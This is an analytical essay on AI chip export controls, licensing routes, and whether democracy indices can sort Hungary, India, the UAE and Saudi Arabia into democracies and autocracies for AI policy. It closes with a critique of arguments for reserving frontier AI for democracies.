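# Hybrid and competitive-authoritarian regimes as AI partners, and the limits of the democracy-autocracy label

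## AI chips, export licences and the language of democracy

Hybrid regimes mix democratic and authoritarian institutions. In one common type, which the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way named competitive authoritarianism, elections are real contests but the incumbent abuses state power to tilt them. Such regimes complicate a popular idea in AI policy, that democracies should lead in advanced AI and that suppliers should keep it away from autocracies. Anyone who wants to act on that idea has to sort countries into the two groups, usually by a single test, the regime label, which classifies each country as either a democracy or an autocracy.

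The democracy-autocracy label fits four states poorly, in different ways. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies on the Persian Gulf. Its leading AI company, G42, is effectively under state control. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) says the hardware planned for the country could be among the largest concentrations of AI computing in the world.

Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, also has a state-backed AI company. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns the company, Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it.

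Hungary belongs to NATO and the European Union, and it elects its parliament in contested multiparty elections. Some democracy indices classify it as a democracy and others do not.

They also disagree about India, the world's most populous country and one that Washington courts as a partner in Asia. India has large ambitions in AI but, as *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out, depends on others for chip design and for much of the cloud infrastructure that runs AI models.

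### Chips, data centres and compute

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type first developed for video games. Developers use them for training, the long computation that produces a model from large amounts of text, images or code, and for inference, which is running the trained model to answer users' questions. Data centres house thousands of these chips and provide the networking, cooling and electricity they need. The resulting processing capacity is called compute.

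Analysts usually count compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so they can add different chips together. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, puts the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. These chips draw over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

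Electricity largely explains why Gulf monarchies feature so prominently here. In a Carnegie Endowment model of data centre economics (2026), how soon a data centre can be connected matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. The model ranks the United States and the UAE highest, and developers' announcements seem consistent with this. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in India, but warns that projects of this size outside the United States and Europe may be more likely to fall through.

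### Why American law covers most of the best chips

American companies design nearly all AI chips. Nvidia alone accounted for about 65.5% of the compute that the five main sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Adding Google, AMD and Amazon brings the American share to roughly 97%. The fifth seller is China's Huawei, which will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. For now, a country that wants a large modern data centre therefore has to buy American-designed chips in practice.

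Most of the factories that make AI chips are outside the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the advanced wafers for the leading designers and does much of the packaging that joins processor and memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The United States still claims some authority over these chips, even though they can be shipped from Taiwan to Riyadh without entering the country.

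American export rules can cover foreign-made goods by two routes. The first applies to goods that contain more than a minimal amount of American content, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. The second, known as the foreign direct product rules, can apply even to goods with no American parts. It can be enough that the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that it comes from a plant that is itself such a product (Faegre Drinker, 2024). Chip factories rely heavily on American design software and equipment, so the second route covers many chips. Washington used it in 2020 to stop foreign firms from making chips for Huawei with American tools, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts.

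Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The American government can regulate those companies at home regardless of its export policy.

### Licences and licence exceptions

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the detailed rules. Following BIS's *About Licensing*, an exporter works out whether the item is subject to the rules, how BIS classifies it, where it is going, who will use it, and for what.

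AI chips are classified by numerical thresholds. The strictest category covers chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). It also covers chips that score as low as 1,600 if their performance density, roughly the score divided by the area of silicon, is at least 5.92. The density test stops designers from splitting one forbidden chip into several small permitted ones.

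If the answers point to a licence requirement, the exporter applies and BIS reviews the deal. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts from the assumption that it will refuse, and some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, BIS makes no such assumption. The Congressional Research Service reports that in January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer top-of-the-range chip, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chances of getting one improved considerably.

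BIS's *License exceptions* defines a licence exception as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence. The exporter checks that the deal meets the conditions, keeps records and ships. Some exceptions have further requirements, such as one for advanced computing that requires the exporter to notify BIS beforehand. With an exception, the government has made its main decision in advance for a whole class of buyers or destinations, whereas with a licence an official reviews a named customer before anything ships and can attach conditions.

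A third possibility is that BIS requires no licence in the first place. All three possibilities now apply in the UAE, depending on the buyer and the goods, under a July 2026 BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Emirati government agencies and approved companies can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. They can also use a licence exception to obtain certain other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres. Any other buyer in the country still needs a licence for the chips.

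Licensing officials mostly fear diversion, in which controlled chips, or remote use of them, pass to a party the rules are meant to exclude. The fear is well founded, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The range is very wide, as expected for a secret trade, but the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

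### Owning, hosting, renting and holding weights

Newspapers tend to report that a country is "getting" a certain number of chips. This can describe several arrangements, which give the state quite different powers.

Ownership is the strongest claim on the hardware because the owner decides who uses the chips and for what purpose. Humain's 2025 agreement with Nvidia began with a planned 18,000 chips, which Chavez expected Humain to house and operate itself. Saudi officials called the installation a sovereign asset for training national models. The supplier keeps some control through licence conditions, which in the Gulf deals were expected to include usage logs, American inspection rights and bans on Chinese technology and personnel. The supplier also controls further shipments, but chips already delivered keep working even if the owner breaks its commitments.

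A state that hosts AI data centres controls the site, but the company that runs the machines normally decides who can use them. In the 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, Microsoft runs its own cloud service inside data centres that G42 owns. A preliminary 2025 agreement followed the same pattern on a far larger scale. It covered up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year for the UAE, of which 400,000 would reportedly go to American firms operating there and 100,000 to G42. The host state supplies land and electricity, and its police and courts have authority over the site, so it could cut the power or seize the machines in a serious dispute.

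That company also answers to its own government. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals do abroad, so two governments can have jurisdiction over the same data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens, using public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their investment value, and 56% of the value of projects with a reported AI use. These figures are rough, because the researchers could not identify any operator for 36% of the total investment value and stopped collecting data in 2024, before the big Gulf announcements. Still, the larger and more AI-focused a project is, the more likely an American firm is to run it.

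Vendors market local hosting as "sovereign AI". In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that the packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI often change the form of a country's dependence on those companies without ending it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they will fight in court any order to suspend their services, which suggests that the American government could give such an order.

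Renting means using someone else's chips or finished model over a network. It does not imply technical backwardness, since cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Renting is also hard to regulate through export controls because only data crosses a border. For years BIS held that remote access to cloud software was not an export unless the underlying technology was transferred. Meanwhile, American officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips abroad that they could not buy.

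In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a different approach and ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step novel and legally doubtful. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers in friendly democracies lost access along with everyone else, because their access depended on the US government allowing Anthropic to provide it.

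Model weights are the last kind of access and the hardest to take back. They are the numbers that training produces, stored as a file, and they encode everything the model can do. Anyone with a copy can run the model on any adequate hardware, alter it, remove its safety training or pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the companies that make the strongest American models keep theirs secret. Microsoft has considered physically isolating chips and weights in the UAE in what it calls a "vault within a vault". Weights are of limited use without chips, so a state that wants to run a frontier model for millions of people needs both.

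### Democracies, allies and partners

Regime type entered the discussion of these transactions early. One aim of the worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration proposed in January 2025 was to keep American computing power from moving offshore to what the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) calls "nondemocratic, nonallied states". The two adjectives do not always go together in practice. Hungary is a treaty ally, however one classifies its politics. India has no alliance with the United States, and the scheme placed it in the middle tier, which limited the chips it could import.

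The Trump administration withdrew the scheme and struck its Gulf deals that spring, and commentators again framed the issue in terms of regime type. Matthew Eitel, writing for the think tank CEPA, called the buyers "authoritarian states" and noted that the old rule had restricted "democratic allies such as Estonia and Poland". Chavez conceded that the Gulf partnerships "are not with democracies" but thought they could still carry democratic values abroad if the contracts built in transparency and accountability.

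American officials defended the deals in terms other than democracy. The National Security Council spoke of keeping technology out of "the hands of our adversaries". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered American AI to "countries that join America's AI alliance", which seems to be open to any government willing to buy. When BIS gave the UAE its favoured status a year later, it cited in the Federal Register "close military and commercial ties", cooperation against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the country's own export controls, but not its form of government.

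Objections to the Gulf deals suggest that the language of democracy has some substance, though suppliers may be sorting countries by usefulness and trust. "Partner" is hardly a more exact word than "democracy". A supplier has to decide whether a country's firms may buy chips outright, whether American companies may install their own chips there, who may rent chips from abroad, and who may be given a model's weights. It is unclear which of these decisions the regime label is meant to settle, or whether a single yes or no about a country's politics can settle them.

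## How regimes are classified and where the four states fall

A government applying the democracy-autocracy label would probably rely on a published classification. The best known come from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden; Freedom House, an American organisation; and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company in London. All three put the UAE and Saudi Arabia at the undemocratic end. They disagree about Hungary and India, partly because they measure different things and partly because they set the boundaries between categories in different places.

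### Competitive authoritarianism

After the Cold War, many dictatorships began to hold multiparty elections without becoming democracies. Scholars at first tended to describe them as flawed or transitional democracies, assuming they were moving toward full democracy. In *The Rise of Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2002) proposed treating some of them as a separate, non-democratic type. In these regimes the opposition can still challenge the government, and sometimes remove it, through elections, parliament, the courts and the press.

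Levitsky and Way gave the full definition eight years later in *Competitive Authoritarianism*. It requires that civilians govern, that most people regard formal democratic institutions as the main route to power, and that competition be both real and tilted by the incumbent, or "real but unfair" in their phrase.

A regime is not fully authoritarian if competition for executive power is real, which requires that the opposition have a legal way to compete and think it worth using. Levitsky and Way count an election as noncompetitive if the authorities regularly exclude major candidates, if repression or legal controls stop opposition parties from campaigning in public, or if fraud is so massive that the official result has almost nothing to do with how people voted. Lesser fraud does not make an election noncompetitive. In Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, fraud amounted to about 10% of the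 vote, which could change the result but did not make voting pointless.

Full authoritarianism includes closed regimes, which have no national democratic institutions. The book's examples are China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia. Full authoritarianism also includes what the book calls hegemonic regimes, such as Egypt and Kazakhstan, which held elections whose outcome nobody doubted.

By the usual minimum definition, a democracy has free and fair elections, voting rights for all adults, broad civil liberties, and no army, monarch or clergy limiting what elected officials may do. Levitsky and Way also require a reasonably level playing field between government and opposition. A regime with real competition is not a democracy if the incumbent's abuse of the state violates even one of free elections, civil liberties or the level playing field.

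The level playing field matters most in disputed cases. Every incumbent has some advantages, so the test is whether they seriously weaken the opposition's ability to compete. Levitsky and Way give two reasons for making this a separate criterion. First, unequal access to money and media does much of its damage between elections, so assessments of the election alone often miss it. Second, some of the methods don't violate civil liberties in the ordinary sense. A government that keeps private media friendly through patronage, for example, may break no rule, whereas one that closes a newspaper is clearly attacking press freedom. Levitsky and Way classified Botswana as competitive authoritarian despite its reasonably clean voting and counting, because the contest as a whole was so lopsided.

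*The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2020) describes a newer pattern in which elected leaders give themselves unfair advantages in countries that already had working courts, a free press and strong opposition parties. Hungary is the clearest case. Viktor Orbán's party kept its two-thirds majority in parliament in 2014 with 45% of the vote, without outright fraud on election day and largely without arresting opponents or closing newspapers. The article lists Hungary among 32 competitive authoritarian regimes in 2019. India is not on the list, but Levitsky and Way thought it "may be on the brink".

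These regimes do not reliably turn into democracies. Of the 35 that Levitsky and Way had identified in the early 1990s, fewer than half (15) were democracies in 2019. Ten had never left the category, six had democratised and then slipped back, and four had become fully authoritarian.

### V-Dem's four classes and its grey zone

V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, starts from numerical scores. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts have contributed to its dataset, and 61% of them were born in or live in the main country they assess. Several experts usually answer each question about a country, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media, by choosing a point on a short scale. A statistical model combines their answers, adjusting for differences in how harsh and consistent the experts are, and produces a best estimate with a margin of uncertainty. The project's funders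 include the Swedish Research Council and the European Commission, according to Our World in Data's *The "Regimes of the World" data*.

V-Dem then combines the estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1. The electoral democracy index has five components: suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. V-Dem's codebook defines the index as the average of two quantities. One is a weighted sum, in which suffrage and elected officials count for an eighth each and the other components for a quarter each. The other is the product of all five, so weaknesses compound.

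A country with full suffrage and a fully elected government that scores 0.6 on each of the remaining three components has a sum of 0.70 and a product of 0.22, which gives an index of 0.46. If the three scores were 0.65, the index would be 0.51, enough to cross the 0.5 line between autocracy and democracy.

The liberal democracy index combines the electoral index with a liberal component, which covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and checks on the executive by parliament and the courts.

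The four classes come from Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, who apply a series of cut-offs:

- A country with no multiparty elections for the executive is a closed autocracy.
- A country that holds such elections is an electoral autocracy unless they are free and fair, parties really compete, and the electoral democracy index is above 0.5.
- A country that meets all those conditions is an electoral democracy.
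- It is a liberal democracy if it also scores above 0.8 on the liberal component and does well on access to justice and on transparent, predictably enforced laws.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025. The United States had just dropped from liberal democracy to electoral democracy. Hungary and India are electoral autocracies, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia are closed autocracies.

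V-Dem's electoral autocracy is a much wider class than competitive authoritarianism. It includes Singapore and Ukraine, as well as Russia, Egypt and Kazakhstan, which Levitsky and Way have described as fully authoritarian. Its members' scores on the liberal democracy index range from 0.02 for Nicaragua to 0.38 for Albania, with Hungary near the top at 0.32. Scores also overlap between classes. Jordan, a closed autocracy, scores 0.27, about the same as India, an electoral autocracy, at 0.26. A supplier who knows only that a country is an electoral autocracy therefore knows rather little about how much its courts and parliament restrain the government.

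Every score has a margin of error, so Nord and colleagues place countries whose margin crosses a cut-off in a "grey zone". Thirteen of the countries they class as democracies could be autocracies, and eight they class as autocracies could be democracies. Their best estimate is therefore 87 democracies, with a range of 74 to 95. The ends of the range are unlikely if the errors are independent, since all 21 doubtful cases would have to be autocracies or all would have to be democracies. They are more plausible if the experts share a bias.

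None of the four states is in the grey zone, although Hungary is close to it. Judging by the published scores, the margin is about one standard deviation on each side of a country's score, a range that would contain the true value roughly two times in three. Kenya, at 0.56 on the electoral index with a standard deviation of 0.06, is in the grey zone, while Paraguay, at 0.58 with a similar standard deviation, is not. Hungary's 0.42 is about one and a half standard deviations below the 0.5 line, and India's 0.38 is about two and a half below it. With the wider 95% margin common in statistics, Hungary's range would cross the line and India's would not. Hungary would still need free and fair elections to count as a democracy.

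Three facts about these classes matter to anyone writing them into a rule. V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not the four classes, which remain the work of their authors. V-Dem recalculates the whole dataset every year, so a country's class for a past year can change. The experts score the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures for Hungary rest on its 2022 parliamentary election and do not reflect the one in 2026.

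### Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit

Freedom House assesses how much freedom people have in practice, whoever limits it, so armed groups as well as governments can lower a country's score. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores each country from 0 to 4 on each of 25 indicators, for a total out of 100. Ten indicators cover political rights (40 points) and 15 cover civil liberties (60 points).

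Freedom House gives political rights and civil liberties equal weight when it decides whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free, so a point of political rights counts for more than a point of civil liberties. Two countries with the same total could therefore end up with different statuses.

Freedom House rates Hungary and India Partly Free, with scores of 65 and 62. The Indian government rejects this rating. Both countries were Free in 2005, when Hungary scored 93 and India 76. Hungary lost that status in 2018 and India in 2020. Freedom House rates the UAE and Saudi Arabia Not Free, and both have scored below 20 in recent editions.

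Freedom House's Partly Free category covers 48 countries with 39% of the world's people. Freedom House describes them as places where some democratic institutions exist alongside weak protection of rights, so an official who needs a yes-or-no answer could reasonably count them as democracies, as autocracies or as neither. They are also the least stable group. More than 85% of the countries rated Free in 2005 were still Free 20 years later, and 71% of those rated Not Free had not moved. Fewer than half of the Partly Free countries kept their status, with 19 falling to Not Free and nine rising to Free. A data centre may easily still be running after the rating that justified supplying its chips has changed.

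The Economist Intelligence Unit has its own definition of "hybrid regime". Its *Democracy Index 2018* (2019) scores 165 states and two territories from 0 to 10 in five categories: electoral process and pluralism, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation and political culture. It then classifies each by its average score. Those above 8 are full democracies, those above 6 are flawed democracies, those above 4 are hybrid regimes, and the rest are authoritarian.

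A hybrid regime in this sense is a country with a middling to low score. It typically has elections marred by irregularities, pressure on the opposition, widespread corruption and courts that are not independent. Levitsky and Way's tests concern only the contest for power, but this score also counts turnout, public attitudes and administrative competence. A weak state could therefore land in the hybrid band despite fairly honest elections, and a well-run state could stay above it even if its government has given itself an unfair advantage over the opposition.

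Hungary appears to be such a case. The 2018 edition classified both Hungary and India as flawed democracies rather than hybrid regimes, while Levitsky and Way's list for 2019 classified Hungary as competitive authoritarian. Readers who see "hybrid" in a policy paper need to check which scheme it uses.

### Mixed regimes and autocratic partners

The classifications in the table are not all from the same year, so a difference between two columns may partly reflect real change in the country.

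| State | Levitsky and Way, 2019 | V-Dem class, 2025 | V-Dem electoral index | V-Dem liberal index | Freedom House, 2025 | Economist Intelligence Unit, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Competitive authoritarian | Electoral autocracy | 0.42 | 0.32 | 65, Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| India | Democracy, possibly "on the brink" | Electoral autocracy | 0.38 | 0.26 | 62, Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
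| UAE | Fully authoritarian by the 2010 tests | Closed autocracy | 0.10 | 0.08 | Not Free | Authoritarian |
| Saudi Arabia | Fully authoritarian (named in the 2010 book) | Closed autocracy | 0.02 | 0.05 | Not Free | Authoritarian |

There is no significant disagreement about the lower half of the table. Saudi Arabia ranks last of 179 countries on V-Dem's electoral index, below North Korea, which holds nominal elections. The UAE ranks 172nd. No plausible change to the weights or cut-offs would make either country a democracy, and experts can easily tell that neither elects its executive.

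Whether Hungary and India, the more democratic two of the four states, qualify as partners depends on the index and the cutoff. A supplier would exclude both if it admitted only countries that V-Dem classes as democracies, or only those that Freedom House rates Free. It would admit both if it excluded only countries rated Not Free. The Economist Intelligence Unit's 2018 edition classed both as flawed democracies. The sources also differ on which of the two is more democratic. Levitsky and Way were more worried about Hungary, while V-Dem and Freedom House now score India slightly lower.

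The democracy-autocracy label can cause problems for two separate reasons. Hungary and India are hard to classify because their regimes are mixed or disputed. Some evidence supports each classification, and reasonable people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the label. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are clearly autocracies, but they don't fit a policy that promises to keep advanced AI from autocracies, because the supplier has decided to treat them as partners anyway.

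The two problems need different remedies. A finer scale, better data or a formal grey zone might help with Hungary and India, since officials could then attach conditions to a doubtful case instead of forcing it into one class. These changes would not help with the Gulf states. A supplier that sells to them has to give a reason that outweighs regime type, admit that regime type was never the test, or stop selling. The difficulty of classifying India is not an argument for selling to Saudi Arabia, though commentators who say that "these labels are messy" sometimes come close to treating it as one.

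Washington's chip sales to two absolute monarchies call into question whether it means what it says about democracy. Concluding from those sales that democracy indices are worthless would be the reverse mistake, because the indices classified both states correctly.

### Expert judgement and cut-offs

The main objection to V-Dem's data is that they depend on experts' opinions, which can drift. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by Andrew Little and Anne Meng, used indicators that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, whether leaders get round term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. These showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade, although average expert scores had fallen. Simulations showed that growing pessimism among the experts could have caused the fall, though Little and Meng did not claim to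 have proved that it did. Leaders might instead have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice, but Little and Meng thought the existing evidence did not justify that conclusion.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied the same year in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that countable indicators cover only part of what democracy means, and that supposedly objective indicators also involve judgement. They also looked for evidence that their experts had become more pessimistic and found little.

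Little and Meng's flat trend lines are reassuring if governments now undermine democracy by stuffing ballot boxes and jailing editors, since counting should reveal that. But the counts will miss most of the damage if governments do it as Levitsky and Way say Orbán did, by packing the constitutional court, redrawing districts and helping friendly businessmen buy up the media. These methods also leave the most room for an expert's general impression of a country to influence its score.

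V-Dem's own figures are compatible with either view. In a commentary included in the report by Nord and colleagues, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Knutsen and Jan Teorell, four of the project's five principal investigators, stand by the data but find some of the report's conclusions overstated. They note that in countries that still hold elections, the average quality of those elections has not significantly declined over the past decade. The fall began with freedom of expression and freedom of organisation, which are harder to observe. Between 2024 and 2025, the worldwide average on the electoral index fell only from 0.485 to 0.483.

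Expert pessimism would not affect how the Gulf monarchies are classified, and its effect on Hungary and India can be roughly estimated. The worldwide average on the liberal democracy index has fallen by about 0.04 since its peak in 2012. If pessimism caused the whole fall and lowered every country's electoral index by the same amount, adding 0.04 back would raise Hungary to 0.46 and India to 0.42. Both would still be under the line, though Hungary would probably enter the grey zone.

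The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the bias is spread evenly. Experts might have become especially pessimistic about countries with bad international press, such as Hungary and India. Hungary would need a correction of 0.08 to reach the line. India would need 0.12, three times the worldwide fall, which seems a lot to attribute to pessimism.

Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, the cut-offs would still be a problem. The four investigators call the breakpoints between V-Dem's classes "arbitrary" because the underlying indices are continuous. A country can be nearly identical to one in another class and very different from others in its own. Fiji, at 0.51 on the electoral index, is a democracy, and Benin, at 0.49, is an autocracy. The gap between them is about a third of the standard deviation of either score. V-Dem puts both in the grey zone, but a rule that uses the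 regime label has no such zone and would treat them as differently as Norway and North Korea.

Comparisons between datasets show the same difficulty. Lührmann and colleagues found that their classifications differed from those of earlier datasets in 7% to 12% of cases, each case being one country in one year. They were generally stricter, more often classifying a regime with manipulated elections as an autocracy. Most cases are easy to classify, so the disagreements are likely to cluster among regimes like Hungary's, where a supplier would most need to consult an index.

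How one disputed country is classified can also change global figures. Nord and colleagues report that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, including India's 1.4 billion. If V-Dem reclassified India as a democracy, the share would drop to about 56%, even if nothing changed in how India is governed. Arguments for democratic leadership in AI often cite how much of the world is autocratic, and that figure depends heavily on India's classification.

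Moving the cut-off would only change which countries are near it. A cut-off of 0.41 on the electoral index would admit Hungary, Thailand, Lebanon and Singapore but not India. Admitting India would require lowering it to 0.38, which would also admit Georgia, Tunisia, the Philippines, Ivory Coast and Ukraine. These countries would still have to pass V-Dem's separate test of free and fair elections, and several would presumably fail it. An official who chose 0.38 because it admitted India would be using the number to justify a decision already made on other grounds.

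## The case for reserving advanced AI for democracies

The proposal that democracies should lead in AI predates the Gulf deals. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) argued that the United States and its democratic allies could lead in AI and use that lead to advance security and prosperity worldwide. O'Keefe modeled the proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which Eisenhower used America's lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about its peaceful uses.

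In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people. He calls this proposed alliance of democracies an "entente".

Neither author sets out every step from a country's form of government to its access to chips. A full argument for using the regime label as the test needs five premises:

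1. Control of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and of large amounts of compute gives a government decisive power over its own people and its rivals.
2. Democracies are more constrained in using that power.
3. Outsiders can observe a country's regime type, and it is stable over the life of a data centre.
4. The national label carries over to the firms and sites that hold the chips.
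5. Any workable alternative is easier to game.

The conclusion is that a country's access to AI chips and the strongest models should depend on whether it is labeled a democracy. Amodei explicitly argues for the first two premises. Any yes-or-no rule depends on the other three, which the companies' statements only partly support.

### Power over citizens and rivals

A ruler needs police, censors and soldiers to repress a population, and some of them will refuse the worst orders. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that powerful AI would remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen. An AI that read billions of conversations could list everyone who disagreed with the government, and another could spend years shaping one person's opinions.

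The advantage over other countries could be just as great. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026, Amodei imagines a nation with 100 million AI "geniuses" that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, intelligence and making drones. He thinks a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next, so the leader might pull further ahead.

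Amodei argues that nuclear weapons may not be enough to deter an attack, because AI could help find hidden submarines, and surveillance and propaganda might subdue a country without any clear moment for retaliation. He admits that all of this may prove infeasible.

For chip exports, a more damaging objection is that most buyers don't develop frontier models. A government with a large data centre can run such models at scale if it has the weights, but running them doesn't enable it to build better ones. Amodei accepts this. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI (which include the United States), non-democratic countries with large data centres (which include the UAE) and then AI companies.

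Proponents reply that a host government could seize the site and use the AI inside it. Amodei thinks data centres abroad pose little risk unless they are very large, but some will be. The projects announced for the UAE total 5 gigawatts, about half the power that all the world's AI chips drew at the start of 2026. The first premise is therefore somewhat persuasive for a country with an enormous data centre, but hardly so for one that buys a few thousand chips.

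In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's politics. One reason to agree is that developers may be unable to control the systems they are racing to build. If so, a democracy that won the race might gain no power from it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a democratic lead would help make AI development safer. A close race would push companies to release models sooner and with fewer safety checks, while a lead of 12 to 24 months would leave some time for care. The lead helps only if those ahead use the time for safety, and competition among American companies could easily use it up. Amodei proposes addressing this with a common legal framework for companies in democracies. The ChinAI newsletter's response to the paper, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares the company's certainty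 on the subject to religious dogma.

### Whether democracies restrain themselves

Amodei trusts democracies with AI because their laws normally stop the army and intelligence agencies from turning on citizens. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the army's role in law enforcement. OpenAI similarly argues in its principles for national security partnerships that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI.

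These safeguards depend on people too. An illegal crackdown needs soldiers who will carry it out, but a handful of officials could direct a drone army. Amodei raises this problem himself and adds that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He wants new rules that would ban fully autonomous weapons at home and stop agencies from buying bulk personal data from brokers. If the United States needs those rules, its government is less constrained now than the premise requires.

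Regime type also mainly describes how a state treats its own people, and a thoroughly democratic country can still be dangerous to others. Current Affairs, an American magazine, objects that Amodei would strengthen a military that had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That rules out mass surveillance of citizens much more clearly than it rules out an unjust war.

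Defenders of the premise can fall back on comparing democracies with closed autocracies. In a democracy, voters can remove a government that abuses AI, and judges and journalists can obstruct it before the next election. A closed autocracy has very weak checks of this kind, or none. The comparison seems to be a good argument about repression at home but a poor one about the use of force abroad.

### Labels, sites and loopholes

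Nobody in this debate defends the third premise at length. It is easy to accept for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which every index classifies the same way, but harder to accept for mixed regimes, whose Freedom House ratings have often changed over 20 years.

A supplier may not need 20 years of stability, however. Amodei expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within the next several years, and chips become obsolete quickly. If the changes Freedom House recorded came at a steady rate and no country left a category and returned, at least 96% of Free countries would keep their status over five years, as would about 92% of Not Free countries and at most 84% of Partly Free ones. A one-in-six chance that a Partly Free country changes status is tolerable for a licence that officials can revisit, but harder to accept for model weights, which nobody can recall.

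The fourth premise rests on the host government's authority over the site, which no contract removes. Amodei still sees some case for large data centres in countries with varied forms of government, particularly if companies from democracies control them, because the extra capacity could help democracies compete with China. Overall, he advises caution where institutional safeguards and the rule of law are weak. This test differs slightly from regime type. V-Dem classifies Singapore as an electoral autocracy, for example, but foreign investors trust its commercial courts.

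The national label is less useful against diversion. Anthropic's paper cites American prosecutors who charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker based in California, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. If the charges are true, Supermicro's being based in America did not prevent the diversion. The chips in Southeast Asia could serve Chinese firms without leaving the place they were exported to. Supporters of the label can add checks on customers and remote users, but much of the protection would then come from those checks rather than the label.

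Simplicity is the best argument for the fifth premise. An official can look up how a country is classified in a minute, and decades of free elections are harder for a government to fake than a pledge is to sign.

In a proposal to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, suggested that countries which commit to "democratic AI principles" could enter the most favoured tier of export destinations. Almost any government could make that commitment. He also suggested stricter treatment for countries with a history of letting restricted technology reach China, and a government would find it much harder to fake its record. At least one workable test, a country's record of protecting restricted technology, is therefore no easier to game than the democracy label.

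Governments can also game the label by holding unfair elections, and suppliers can do so by picking an index or cut-off that suits them.

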